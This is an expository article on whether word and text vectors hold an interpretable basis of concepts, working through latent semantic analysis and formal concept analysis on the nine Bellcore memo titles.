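# Whether word and text vectors contain an interpretable basis of concepts

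## What a basis of concepts would be

Distributional semantics studies word meaning through where words occur. A computer counts which words in a large body of text appear near each other, or in which documents they appear, and converts the counts into a list of numbers for each word. Words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Search systems have used these lists to find documents that share a query's topic but none of its words, and large language models still begin by turning text into lists of numbers learned from text.

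A list of this kind is good for comparing words. A separate and harder question is whether it also contains basic concepts that could combine to form the meaning of any word or text, much as red, green and blue combine to form the colours on a screen.

### From the company of words to a table

The method assumes the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris argued for it in *Distributional Structure* (1954) by comparing the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As a collection of utterances grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same surroundings, except in sentences about the words themselves. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some surroundings, but a speaker asked to fill the gap in a sentence about an eye examination will rarely offer "lawyer". Harris concluded that the difference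 in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their surroundings, which can be counted.

The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*. His example was "ass", part of whose meaning is that it often follows "you silly". Similarly, "cow" often occurs with "milk", while "tigress" does not. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, compared Firth with Harris and found that their theories were quite different. Harris looked only at linguistic forms, while Firth also counted the speakers, the objects around them and their actions as context. Vectors computed from text alone are therefore closer to Harris's theory than to Firth's. Brunila and LaViolette add that the papers that introduced word vectors in the 1990s generally cited neither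 linguist.

Harris also cautioned that language does not match any independent structure of meanings one to one, and that a word need not have a single central meaning. The distributional hypothesis gives grounds for calling two words more or less alike, but it does not guarantee that a list of concepts underlies their similarity.

To turn a corpus (a body of texts) into numbers, a researcher chooses which words to represent and what to count as a context. *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* (Lenci, 2018) describes the main options. If the contexts are whole texts, words on the same topic, such as "car" and "race", get similar vectors. If the contexts are neighbouring words, words for things with shared attributes, such as "car" and "van", tend to get similar vectors.

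*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) used whole texts and illustrated the procedure with the titles of nine technical memoranda from Bellcore, an American telephone research company. Five titles (c1 to c5) concern human-computer interaction, and four (m1 to m4) concern graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

| Label | Title | Words shared with other titles |
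|---|---|---|
| c1 | Human machine interface for Lab ABC computer applications | human, interface, computer |
| c2 | A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | survey, user, computer, system, response, time |
| c3 | The EPS user interface management system | EPS, user, interface, system |
| c4 | System and human system engineering testing of EPS | system (twice), human, EPS |
| c5 | Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement | user, response, time |
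| m1 | The generation of random, binary, unordered trees | trees |
| m2 | The intersection graph of paths in trees | graph, trees |
| m3 | Graph minors IV: Widths of trees and well-quasi-ordering | graph, minors, trees |
| m4 | Graph minors: A survey | graph, minors, survey |

The last column lists the words that occur in more than one title, leaving aside function words such as "of" and "the". There are twelve of them, and counting them title by title gives the next table, in which an empty cell stands for zero:

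| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 1 | 1 |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |
| human | 1 |  |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |  |
| interface | 1 |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |  |  |
| user |  | 1 | 1 |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |
| system |  | 1 | 1 | 2 |  |  |  |  |  |
| response |  | 1 |  |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |
| time |  | 1 |  |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |
| EPS |  |  | 1 | 1 |  |  |  |  |  |
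| survey |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |  |  | 1 |
| trees |  |  |  |  |  | 1 | 1 | 1 |  |
| graph |  |  |  |  |  |  | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| minors |  |  |  |  |  |  |  | 1 | 1 |

The table keeps only word counts, not word order or grammar. Deerwester and colleagues picked these titles and words so that their method would give a tidy result, so the table illustrates the method well but provides no evidence that it works. Their real experiments used collections of one to two thousand abstracts, with vocabularies of five to seven thousand words.

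### Vectors, bases and dictionaries

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. Each row of the table is a nine-dimensional vector for a word, and each column is a twelve-dimensional vector for a title. Vectors like these, computed from the contexts in which words occur, are called distributional vectors.

One can also picture a vector as an arrow from a fixed starting point, and then two vectors are alike if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors *u* and *v* one multiplies the numbers position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

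$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. "Response" and "time" have identical rows, so their cosine is 1. "User" and "system" share titles c2 and c3, and their cosine is 2/(√3 × √6), or about 0.47. "Human" and "trees" share no title, so their cosine is 0. "Human" and "user" also have a cosine of 0, although their meanings are related. Deerwester and colleagues compressed the table using singular value decomposition to correct cases like this. More text also helps. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer". With only those three counts for each word, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

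A basis is a set of directions that combine to give every vector in a space in exactly one way. On a flat map, an arrow pointing east and an arrow pointing north form a basis, because every place lies some distance east and some distance north of the starting point (a negative distance for west or south), and only one pair of distances leads to it. Arrows pointing north-east and north-west would also form a basis. In the Bellcore table, the nine titles are a basis for the words, since "human" is one part c1 and one part c4.

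If we add a north-east arrow to the east and north ones, the set is no longer a basis, because a place can now be described in more than one way. A place one mile east and one mile north can be described as a mile along each of the old arrows, about 1.41 miles along the new one, or some mixture of all three. But if every place of interest lies along one of the three arrows, and a description may use only one arrow, each place has a single description again. A set like this is called a dictionary. It usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, and each vector needs only a few of them.

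Dictionaries appeal to people who look for concepts because there are far more concepts than dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the vector of a text *x* as

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,a_1+z_2(x)\,a_2+\dots+z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here each *a* is a direction that stands for one concept, and each *z* is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts, *M*, may be very large, but at most *K* of the *z* values are nonzero for any one text. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final involves tennis, two players, a final, England and few other concepts.

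Peng and colleagues also proved that any dictionary smaller than this one that still describes every vector exactly must allow at least twice as many directions per text. The proof requires the directions to be distinct enough for the vector to determine the *z* values, and the texts to show every combination of *K* features in sufficiently varied proportions. Their informal example is a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. The person might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are simpler. The theorem applies only to vectors that are sums of this kind, and only experiments can settle whether the vectors inside language models are.

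### Vectors that a network learns

Counting is the oldest way to obtain word vectors, but neural networks can also learn them. Jurafsky and Martin describe word2vec, a program from the early 2010s that is trained to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another ("jam" is likely near "apricot", but "aardvark" is not). The weights it learns become the vectors. Vectors learned this way are called word embeddings and typically have between 50 and 1,000 dimensions. The third number in a row of the Bellcore table counts a word's occurrences in title c3, but the third number in an embedding doesn't correspond to any particular text or neighbouring word. According to Lenci, it is usually difficult, if not impossible, to give such a dimension a clear meaning.

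A language model is a much larger network than word2vec. It also learns from the contexts in which words appear, by predicting the next word of a text. It processes its input in a series of stages called layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using weights fixed in training, and outputs one number. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. A language model's activations for "mouse" differ between a sentence about cheese and one about a laptop, whereas the word2vec vector for "mouse" is the same in every sentence.

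### Concepts and ambiguous words

Concept mining is the extraction of concepts from documents, usually texts. Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as a concept. In *Dictionary-Based Concept Mining* (2014) it is a general idea, while in *A Fuzzy Similarity Based Concept Mining Model for Text Classification* (2012) it is a word or phrase in the document. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) distinguishes concept extraction, which has no predefined classes, from named-entity recognition, which sorts items such as names into predefined classes.

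Words and concepts do not match one to one, so the twelve rows of the Bellcore table, each for a word, are not a list of concepts. People often use different words for the same thing. Deerwester and colleagues cite a finding that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. A single word can also have several meanings, as "chip" does for silicon and potato. The "trees" and "minors" in the Bellcore titles are mathematical objects, but if the table also covered forestry and family law, each word would still have only one row for all its senses. A method that gives each word one vector places that vector at a weighted average of the word's senses. Deerwester and colleagues point out that for a word like "bank", this average may resemble none of the real meanings. Thesauri and other reference works can help separate the senses, but people have to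 write them first.

### Five requirements

A concept basis would be a basis or dictionary whose members each stand for one concept. One might reasonably want it to have five properties, and a set can easily have one of them without another.

A set is complete if it can express everything in the data. The labels "human-computer interaction" and "graph theory" are readable and sort the Bellcore titles correctly, but they are far from complete, because c1 and c5 get the same label even though they share no indexed words. The twelve indexed words are complete with respect to the table, since they reproduce every column. Without "trees" they would not be, because m1 contains no other indexed word and its column would be all zeros.

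Complete sets are often wasteful. A set is minimal if nothing can go without loss of completeness, and the twelve words fail here. "Time" always has the same count as "response", so one of the two is superfluous. Less obviously, "EPS" is superfluous as well. In all nine titles its count equals

$$\text{human}-\text{interface}+2\times\text{user}-2\times\text{response}$$

A similar formula gives "system", and nine words are enough to work out all twelve. The formula is an accident of the table's small size and doesn't explain what EPS is. Being able to calculate all the words from some of them doesn't mean that fewer concepts are enough to explain them.

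The nine remaining words are complete and minimal, but other sets of nine would be too. One could keep "time" and drop "response", or keep "EPS" and work out "human" from it. Uniqueness means that whoever analyses the same data arrives at the same set, apart from trivial differences such as order. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a neater example, in which objects come in three colours and three shapes. Six units (red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle) can describe every object, using two units for each. Nine units, one for each combination such as "blue square", can also describe every object, using one unit for each. If units may be added but not subtracted, neither set can lose a unit and still describe every object. Most people would prefer the six, because a blue square divides naturally into blue and square,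 but a method that favours short descriptions will tend to choose the nine. Leask and colleagues therefore require units to be atomic, meaning that they do not divide into smaller ones, and call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

A set is interpretable if people can read it. It can easily lose this property without losing any information. For example, if we replace the counts of "trees" and "survey" with their sum and difference, anyone can recover the original counts. The new set is therefore as complete and minimal as the old one, but "trees plus survey" doesn't name anything. This hardly matters for some purposes. Deerwester and colleagues needed only the relative positions of words and documents, and they didn't try to interpret the directions their method produced.

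The last requirement is that each member have a meaning by itself. A set of directions may be readable as a group even though no single direction in it stands for a concept. For example, the position of a clock's hour hand can be described by how far its tip lies to the right of the centre and how far above it. The two numbers together give the hour, but neither is enough alone, since the tip is equally far to the right at one o'clock and at five, and equally high at two and at ten.

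## Latent semantic analysis: concepts as directions

Deerwester and colleagues developed latent semantic analysis (LSA) to find relevant documents that a search by matching words would miss. They treated each document as a small sample of what its author could have written on the topic. For example, a title about human-computer interaction that lacks the word "user" could easily have contained it. LSA uses the whole table of words and documents to estimate which words suit which documents. In doing so, it replaces the separate words with a smaller number of directions, which are candidates for a concept basis.

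### From the table to its axes

Most users of LSA begin by weighting the counts. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, replaced the number of times that word *i* occurs in text *j*, written *f*, with

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\ln(1+f_{ij})}{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

where *p* is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in text *j*. Because of the logarithm, two occurrences in one text count only about 1.6 times as much as one. The quantity *H*, called entropy, is large for words that occur evenly across many texts and so give little hint of which text they came from. In the Bellcore table, each occurrence of "minors" (two titles) would get a weight of 1, and each occurrence of "trees" (three titles) a weight of 0.63. Deerwester and colleagues used plain counts, and the example below does too.

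The next step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any table *X* as a product of three others:

$$X=TSD'$$

For the Bellcore table, *T* has a row for each of the twelve words and a column for each of nine new axes. *D* has a row for each title and the same nine columns, and the prime means that its rows and columns change places. *S* holds nine positive numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a single cell of the table the formula becomes

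$$x_{ij}=s_1t_{i1}d_{j1}+s_2t_{i2}d_{j2}+\dots+s_9t_{i9}d_{j9}$$

Each count is thus a sum of nine products, one for each axis. Each product is the axis's strength times the word's weight on that axis (its loading) times the title's loading on it.

The first axis is the direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, measured by the sum of the squared counts. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, but it must be orthogonal to the first, meaning at right angles to it. Each later axis must be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For the nine titles, the singular values fall from 3.34 on the first axis and 2.54 on the second to only 0.36 on the ninth. These are the words' loadings on the first three axes, as Deerwester and colleagues give them:

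| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| human | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| interface | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| user | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.34 |
| system | 0.64 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
| response | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.43 |
| time | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.43 |
| EPS | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| survey | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| trees | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| graph | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
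| minors | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

### How "human" and "user" become similar

With all nine axes, the product reproduces the original counts exactly. LSA keeps only the *k* largest singular values and sets the others to zero. Of all the tables that *k* axes can produce, the result has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. Two axes keep about 57% of the sum of squared counts in the Bellcore table.

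The new table contains estimates where the old one had counts. Title m4, "Graph minors: A survey", does not contain "trees", but its new entry for "trees" is

$$3.34\times0.01\times0.08+2.54\times0.49\times0.53\approx0.66$$

because m4 contains "graph" and "minors", which occur with "trees" in other titles. The entry for "survey" in m4 falls from 1 to 0.42. Deerwester and colleagues wanted an inexact fit, since they believed that some of the zeros in the table should have been ones and some of the ones zeros.

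To place a word in the reduced space, one multiplies its loadings by the singular values. This puts "human" at (0.735, −0.279) and "user" at (1.336, 0.152), and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{0.735\times1.336-0.279\times0.152}{0.786\times1.345}\approx0.89$$

In the original table, the cosine of "human" and "user" was 0 because the two words never share a title. But every indexed word that shares a title with "human" ("interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS") also shares one with "user", and two axes are too few to keep the two words apart. The cosine of "human" and "trees", which was also 0, drops to about −0.33. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) reports the same change using correlations. The correlation between "human" and "user" rises from −0.38 to 0.94, and that between "human" and "minors" falls from −0.29 to −0.83.

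Documents get positions in the same way, from their rows in *D*. A query is treated as a very short document, positioned at a rescaled average of its words' positions. Deerwester and colleagues tried the query "human computer interaction", but only its first two words are in the table. Word matching finds only c1, c2 and c4. In the two-dimensional space, all five titles on human-computer interaction have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the query, including c3 and c5, which contain none of its words. The graph theory titles all have much lower cosines.

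### "Artificial concepts"

The gains were smaller on real collections. Deerwester and colleagues ran 30 queries on 1,033 medical abstracts, using 100 axes for LSA. Average precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, was 0.51 for LSA and 0.45 for plain word matching. They warned that the medical collection probably came from keyword searches on the same 30 queries, which would make its topics unusually easy to separate. Both methods scored 0.11 on 1,460 information science abstracts.

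Deerwester and colleagues suggested thinking of the axes, roughly, as "artificial concepts", each a component of meaning common to many words and documents. A word's meaning would then be a list of *k* numbers, one for each concept. But they did not try to describe the concepts in words or rotate the axes to make them more meaningful. Borko and Bernick, by contrast, had applied a related technique to 260 abstracts in 1963 and chosen 21 axes because they could interpret them. Deerwester and colleagues thought that so few axes lost too much information. They also doubted that relations between concepts have the form of a flat space with straight axes. They expected local hierarchies and interacting meanings, which a space with enough dimensions could only approximate.

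Landauer and colleagues compared the axes to the semantic features that some linguists and psychologists propose as the building blocks of word meaning. They said that connecting the axes to features people can interpret "poses daunting technical and conceptual problems", and that few people had tried to do it.

### A vocabulary test and a theory of knowledge

Landauer and Dumais applied latent semantic analysis (LSA) to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, taking one passage from each of 30,473 articles. They kept about 300 axes for a vocabulary of 60,768 words. They then tested LSA on 80 retired questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question asks which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word, and LSA's answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. LSA scored 64.4%, while applicants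 to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions.

They also estimated how much a text improves the vectors of words it does not contain. They replaced a test word with a nonsense word in a chosen number of passages, and varied how many other passages went into the analysis. The nonsense word's vector improved as they added passages without it. From these results they estimated that a simulated seventh grader who reads 50 paragraphs a day would gain about ten words a day, which is close to the rate of real schoolchildren. They also estimated that three quarters of the gain would be in words that were not in the paragraph just read.

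Landauer and Dumais's cautious interpretation is that the statistics of word use contain much of the information that people need for a vocabulary test. Their bolder one is that people acquire knowledge in general through a similar process, which would explain how they come to know more than their experience seems to provide. They supposed that the brain does something with roughly the same effect as an SVD, not that it carries one out.

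The test result supports the cautious interpretation well, but it provides no evidence that the 300 axes are concepts. The answers depend only on the cosines between words, which rotating the axes would not change. The cosines are also a coarse guide to meaning. Landauer and colleagues found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs both had an average cosine of about 0.18, more than twelve times that of unrelated words. "Physician" had a slightly higher cosine with "nurse" (0.47) than with "doctor" (0.41).

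### How many dimensions?

Researchers choose the number of axes that gives the best results on a task, though if the axes were basic concepts, the data would ideally determine how many there are. In the medical collection, average precision rose from 0.25 with 10 axes to 0.52 with 100. On the TOEFL questions, Landauer and Dumais found a peak near 300 axes. After a correction for guessing, the score was about 53% at that peak, 13% with two or three axes, and 16% with the weighted table and no reduction.

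Landauer and Dumais used a story about three houses to explain why using fewer dimensions can help. Jack estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He tells Jill the estimates by telephone, and she can draw a triangle that fits them. If Jack then adds that all the houses stand on one straight road, Jill knows his estimates are slightly wrong, because the two shorter distances must add up to the longest. She can correct them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. If the road were curved, however, the same correction would make the estimates worse. They argued that reducing the dimensions similarly improves estimates of similarity if the number kept is close to the number in the source, which for language would be the writer's own space of meanings.

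This account explains why some number of dimensions might work best, but it doesn't predict 300. Landauer (2003), in *On what Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA/LSI) does and doesn't do*, acknowledged that the strong dependence on the right number "lacks a satisfying formal explanation". A space of 250 to 350 dimensions could give results two to four times as good as a space with far more or far fewer. Landauer suggested that language itself may have a characteristic number of dimensions. Even if it does, that number would be the size of the space rather than the number of concepts. A space of 300 dimensions can hold far more than 300 concepts if each text involves only a few of them.

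### Why a single axis is hard to read

The first two axes of the Bellcore example, which uses hand-picked titles, look like concepts. "System" and "user" have the highest loadings on the first axis, and "graph" and "trees" on the second, so one might call the axes human-computer interaction and graph theory.

The third axis is more typical. "System", "EPS" and "human" have positive loadings on it, and "response", "time" and "user" have negative ones. The axis partly makes sense as a contrast between titles about the EPS system and titles about response times. But "trees", "graph" and "minors" also have positive loadings, although they never share a title with "EPS". No obvious concept covers all the words at the positive end. The signs are also arbitrary, since reversing every sign on an axis, for both words and titles, leaves the table unchanged.

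The axes are orthogonal, so the products of any two axes' loadings, word by word, add up to zero. All the loadings on the first axis are positive, so every later axis must have both positive and negative loadings. Real topics need not be orthogonal. Human-computer interaction and graph theory share the word "survey", which has positive loadings on both of the first two axes, so other words must have negative loadings on the second axis to compensate. That is partly why "system" has a loading of −0.17 on the graph theory axis. It is hard to say what a negative amount of graph theory would be, and the reduced table also contains negative counts, such as −0.16 occurrences of "human" in m3.

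Words with several senses add to the difficulty, because each word has only one vector. Landauer and Dumais examined "fly" in the sentence "The player caught the high fly to left field". In their encyclopedia space, the vector for "fly" had a cosine of 0.69 with "insect" and 0.53 with "airplane", but only 0.02 with "ball". The average vector of all the words in the sentence was closer to "ball" (0.37) than to "insect" (0.17). They suggested that context might select the relevant part of a word's vector, so that "cells" could mean one thing next to "monks" and another next to "mitochondria". If so, a word's senses would depend on the words around it, and one could not read them off its loadings.

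A space can nevertheless contain a readable direction that is not one of its axes. Landauer and Dumais took the vectors for the numerals 1 to 9 and made a three-dimensional map of the distances between them. The numerals lay in order along the map's main direction, spaced roughly according to the logarithms of their values. Larger numerals are also rarer in English, so the direction may reflect frequency as well as size. Landauer and Dumais found this direction, which the SVD had not singled out, by starting from a group of words they already knew to be related.

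### When the method provably finds topics

Papadimitriou, Raghavan and colleagues (1998), in *Latent Semantic Indexing*, proved that under certain conditions LSA does recover the topics of a collection. They defined a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word, and imagined that a writer produces a document by drawing words at random from these probabilities. Their theorem assumes that:

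- each document has a single topic, and its author's style does not affect the choice of words;
- each topic has its own set of words, these sets do not overlap, and a document takes at most a small share ε of its words, on average, from outside its topic's set;
- no word is very common within a topic;
- the collection is large, with more documents than words;
- the number of axes kept, *k*, equals the number of topics.

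Then documents on the same topic point in almost the same direction in the reduced space, and documents on different topics are almost orthogonal, with an error of order ε. The probability that this holds approaches 1 as the collection grows.

The proof starts with the case in which topics share no words. The table then splits into separate blocks, one for each topic. In a large collection, each block has one direction that is much stronger than its others, so the *k* strongest directions of the whole table include one from each topic. Papadimitriou and colleagues then showed that a few stray words barely change the space these directions span, although the directions themselves may rotate within it. The theorem so guarantees that documents will group by topic, but not that each computed axis will match one topic.

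They also tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents with 20 topics and a vocabulary of 2,000 words, where 95% of each topic's probability went to its own 100 words. In the reduced space, the average angle between two documents on the same topic fell from about 62 degrees to 1 degree, and the average angle between documents on different topics was about 89 degrees. The collection had fewer documents than words, so the effect does not strictly require a collection as large as the theorem assumes.

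Real collections break the other assumptions more seriously, since most documents mix topics and most words appear in several. Papadimitriou and colleagues thought the assumption of a single topic and no style was probably too strong. LSA's performance also depends on how evenly the documents are distributed over topics, and Ando and Lee (2001) derived a precise relationship between the two in *Iterative Residual Rescaling*. In his talk *latent semantic indexing twenty years later*, Papadimitriou pointed out that AI researchers later used essentially the same account of how documents arise to build topic models, which estimate the topics' word probabilities directly.

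Papadimitriou and colleagues also explained how LSA handles synonyms. If two words occur in nearly the same documents, the difference between them is a very weak direction in the table, and LSA discards it. In the Bellcore table, "response" and "time" occur in exactly the same documents, so their loadings are identical on every axis. LSA also discards the difference between words that occur in similar documents but are not synonyms, such as "supply" and "demand" or "war" and "peace", though a set of concepts ought to preserve it.

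### The five requirements

Whether LSA is complete depends on how many axes one keeps. All nine axes of the Bellcore example together reproduce the table, and the set is minimal because dropping any axis would change the result. The reduced version keeps only *k* axes and is deliberately incomplete. It is as economical as possible, since no other *k* directions fit the table more closely, but *k* itself is chosen by trial and error.

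Applying SVD to the same weighted table always gives the same axes, apart from order and sign, as long as no two singular values are equal. Keeping more axes doesn't change the earlier ones. But SVD chooses axes that are orthogonal to each other and that each account for as much of the table as possible, without regard to meaning. Another rule could choose different axes for the same space without changing any of the similarities between words.

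LSA does not meet the last two requirements, except in convenient cases like the first two Bellcore axes. People can usually understand why certain words are close together in the space, but a typical axis has no name, and a word's loading on it means little by itself.

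## Formal concept analysis: concepts as closed sets

Formal concept analysis (FCA), which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1982, describes a concept with a list of objects and a list of the attributes they all share, whereas LSA gives every word a weight on each axis. Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme, in *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis*, trace the two lists to seventeenth-century philosophical logic. They also warn that a formal concept is much narrower than what people usually mean by a concept. There is no definite set of all chairs, for example, because people can disagree about whether something is a chair. FCA starts only after someone has settled such questions and recorded the answers in a table.

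### Two operators

A formal context is a yes-or-no table of which objects have which attributes. In the Bellcore example, the titles can be the objects and the words their attributes. Any count above zero becomes a yes, so the two occurrences of "system" in c4 count the same as one.

Two derivation operators, both written with a prime, lead from one side of the table to the other. For a set of titles *A* and a set of words *B*,

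$$A'=\{\text{words that every title in }A\text{ contains}\}$$

$$B'=\{\text{titles that contain every word in }B\}$$

A formal concept is a pair (*A*, *B*) with *A*′ = *B* and *B*′ = *A*. The set *A* is its extent, and *B* is its intent.

The word "response" occurs in titles c2 and c5, whose shared words are "user", "response" and "time". Only c2 and c5 contain all three, so applying the operators again changes nothing. The sets {c2, c5} and {user, response, time} therefore form a formal concept. A set is closed if applying both operators in turn gives the same set back. The set {response} is not closed, because applying them adds "user" and "time".

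Starting with "time" leads to the same concept because "response" and "time" have identical rows in the table. Every formal concept therefore contains both words or neither, so FCA cannot distinguish them.

"Survey" occurs in c2 and m4, which share no other indexed word, so {c2, m4} and {survey} also form a formal concept. But c2 is about a survey of people's opinions, while m4 is an overview of a branch of mathematics. This concept meets the definition just as fully as the one about response times.

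### The lattice of the nine titles

The Bellcore table has 21 formal concepts:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| all nine titles | no words |
| c2, c3, c5 | user |
| c2, c3, c4 | system |
| m1, m2, m3 | trees |
| m2, m3, m4 | graph |
| c1, c2 | computer |
| c1, c3 | interface |
| c1, c4 | human |
| c2, c3 | user, system |
| c2, c5 | user, response, time |
| c2, m4 | survey |
| c3, c4 | system, EPS |
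| m2, m3 | graph, trees |
| m3, m4 | graph, minors |
| c1 | human, interface, computer |
| c2 | survey, user, computer, system, response, time |
| c3 | EPS, user, interface, system |
| c4 | system, human, EPS |
| m3 | graph, minors, trees |
| m4 | graph, minors, survey |
| no titles | all twelve words |

One concept is a subconcept of another if its extent lies inside the other's. The smaller concept has fewer titles and more words, just as "dog" applies to fewer animals than "mammal" and has more defining properties. Any two formal concepts have a largest common subconcept, their meet, and a smallest common superconcept, their join. The meet of the concepts for "user" and "system" has the extent {c2, c3}. An ordered set in which every two elements have a meet and a join is a lattice, and the set of all formal concepts of a table is its concept lattice.

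Neither of the two topics in the collection is a formal concept. No indexed word occurs in all five titles on human-computer interaction, so the only concept that includes them all is the top one, which contains every title. The same is true of the four titles on graph theory, since m1 lacks "graph" and m4 lacks "trees". LSA separated the two topics easily because it can group titles even when some of the words are missing, whereas a formal concept requires every title in its extent to contain every word in its intent.

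The definitions determine a single lattice for each table, so anyone who analyses this one finds the same 21 concepts. The lattice also keeps all the information in the table, because a title contains a word exactly when some concept includes both.

The drawback is that the number of formal concepts can be exponential in the size of the table, as Ganter and colleagues point out. In the worst case, each title contains every word except one, and each lacks a different word, so every set of words is closed. Twelve such titles and twelve words have 2¹² = 4,096 formal concepts, and thirty of each have more than a billion. Real texts contain only a small part of the vocabulary, so their lattices are far smaller than this limit, but they can still be too large to read.

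### The fewest rules

One can summarise a lattice by its implications, which are rules that every object with certain attributes also has certain others. In an example from Ganter and colleagues, every airline in an alliance that flies to both Europe and the United States also flies to the Asia-Pacific region. In the Bellcore table, where the attributes are words, "EPS" implies "system", "minors" implies "graph", and "response" implies "user" and "time".

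Many implications are redundant. If "EPS" implies "system", then "EPS" and "user" together also imply "system". In 1986, Jean-Louis Guigues and Vincent Duquenne described a list of implications, as short as possible, from which all the others follow. The same table always gives the same list, called the canonical basis or Duquenne-Guigues basis.

To find it, we go through the sets of words from smallest to largest. A set becomes the "if" part of a rule when it is not closed but already satisfies the rules from smaller sets inside it. The "then" part consists of the words that the two operators add to the set. For the nine titles this gives 32 rules, of which 14 only record that two words, such as "human" and "user", never occur in the same title.

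The canonical basis is a set of rules about which words accompany which, rather than a set of concepts. It has the properties a concept basis seems to need, being complete, minimal and unique, but its 32 rules outnumber the 21 concepts they summarise. It also describes only which combinations of words are closed, so it cannot be used to find which titles contain them.

### The fewest factors

Another approach keeps only as many formal concepts as one needs to rebuild the table. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes this as Boolean matrix factorisation. It splits a yes/no table *I* into two smaller ones. Table *P* says which titles have which factors, and table *Q* says which factors include which words:

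$$I_{ij}=\max_{l}\,\min(P_{il},Q_{lj})$$

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula means that title *i* contains word *j* if at least one factor includes both. Factors never cancel each other out, unlike the products that singular value decomposition adds up. If two factors both include the word "user" for the same title, the result is still 1.

Belohlavek and Vychodil proved in *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data* (2010) that formal concepts are optimal factors. If any *k* factors rebuild a table exactly, then *k* or fewer formal concepts can too. This is because any factor can be expanded into a formal concept. When the table is rearranged so that the factor's titles and words are next to each other, the factor is a rectangle filled with yeses. Adding titles and words until no more fit without including a no produces a formal concept that covers everything the original factor covered.

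The Bellcore table needs nine factors. Eight are too few because no factor can cover more than one of these nine entries: c1 with "human", c2 with "computer", c3 with "interface", c4 with "EPS", c5 with "response", m1 with "trees", m2 with "graph", m3 with "minors" and m4 with "survey". For example, a factor that covered both m1 with "trees" and m2 with "graph" would also have to cover m1 with "graph", but m1 does not contain that word.

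The smallest set is not unique, however. One such set consists of the nine concepts generated by the individual titles, including those for m3 alone and m4 alone. Another replaces those two with the concept that pairs {m3, m4} with {graph, minors} and the concept that pairs {c2, m4} with {survey}, and its nine factors still rebuild the table. Only the second set includes the doubtful "survey" concept, and the table gives no reason to prefer either set.

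Finding the fewest factors is also hard. Even with 21 concepts there are 293,930 ways to choose nine, and the best choice for one part of the table depends on what the other factors already cover. *Greedy Discovery of Ordinal Factors* (2023) explains that deciding whether *k* factors are enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the table's size. Practical programs therefore compute a good approximation, often by repeatedly adding the concept that covers the most uncovered entries.

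### Hierarchies learned from text

*Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* (Cimiano, Hotho and Staab, 2005) applied FCA to nouns, using verbs as their attributes. A program parsed each sentence and recorded which nouns were the subject, object or prepositional complement of each verb. If "hotel", "car" and "trip" all appear as objects of the verb "book", they share the attribute "bookable". In an invented example, cars and bikes are both "driveable", but only bikes are "rideable", so the lattice places the concept of rideable things below that of driveable things.

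They worked with about 118 million words of travel texts and general English, and 185 million words of financial news. They compared the results with hand-made hierarchies of 293 concepts for tourism and 1,223 for finance. For each learned group of nouns, they found the hand-made group that overlapped with it most, and divided the number of shared nouns by the number of distinct nouns in the two groups combined. Precision is the average of these overlaps, and recall is the same average computed starting from the hand-made groups.

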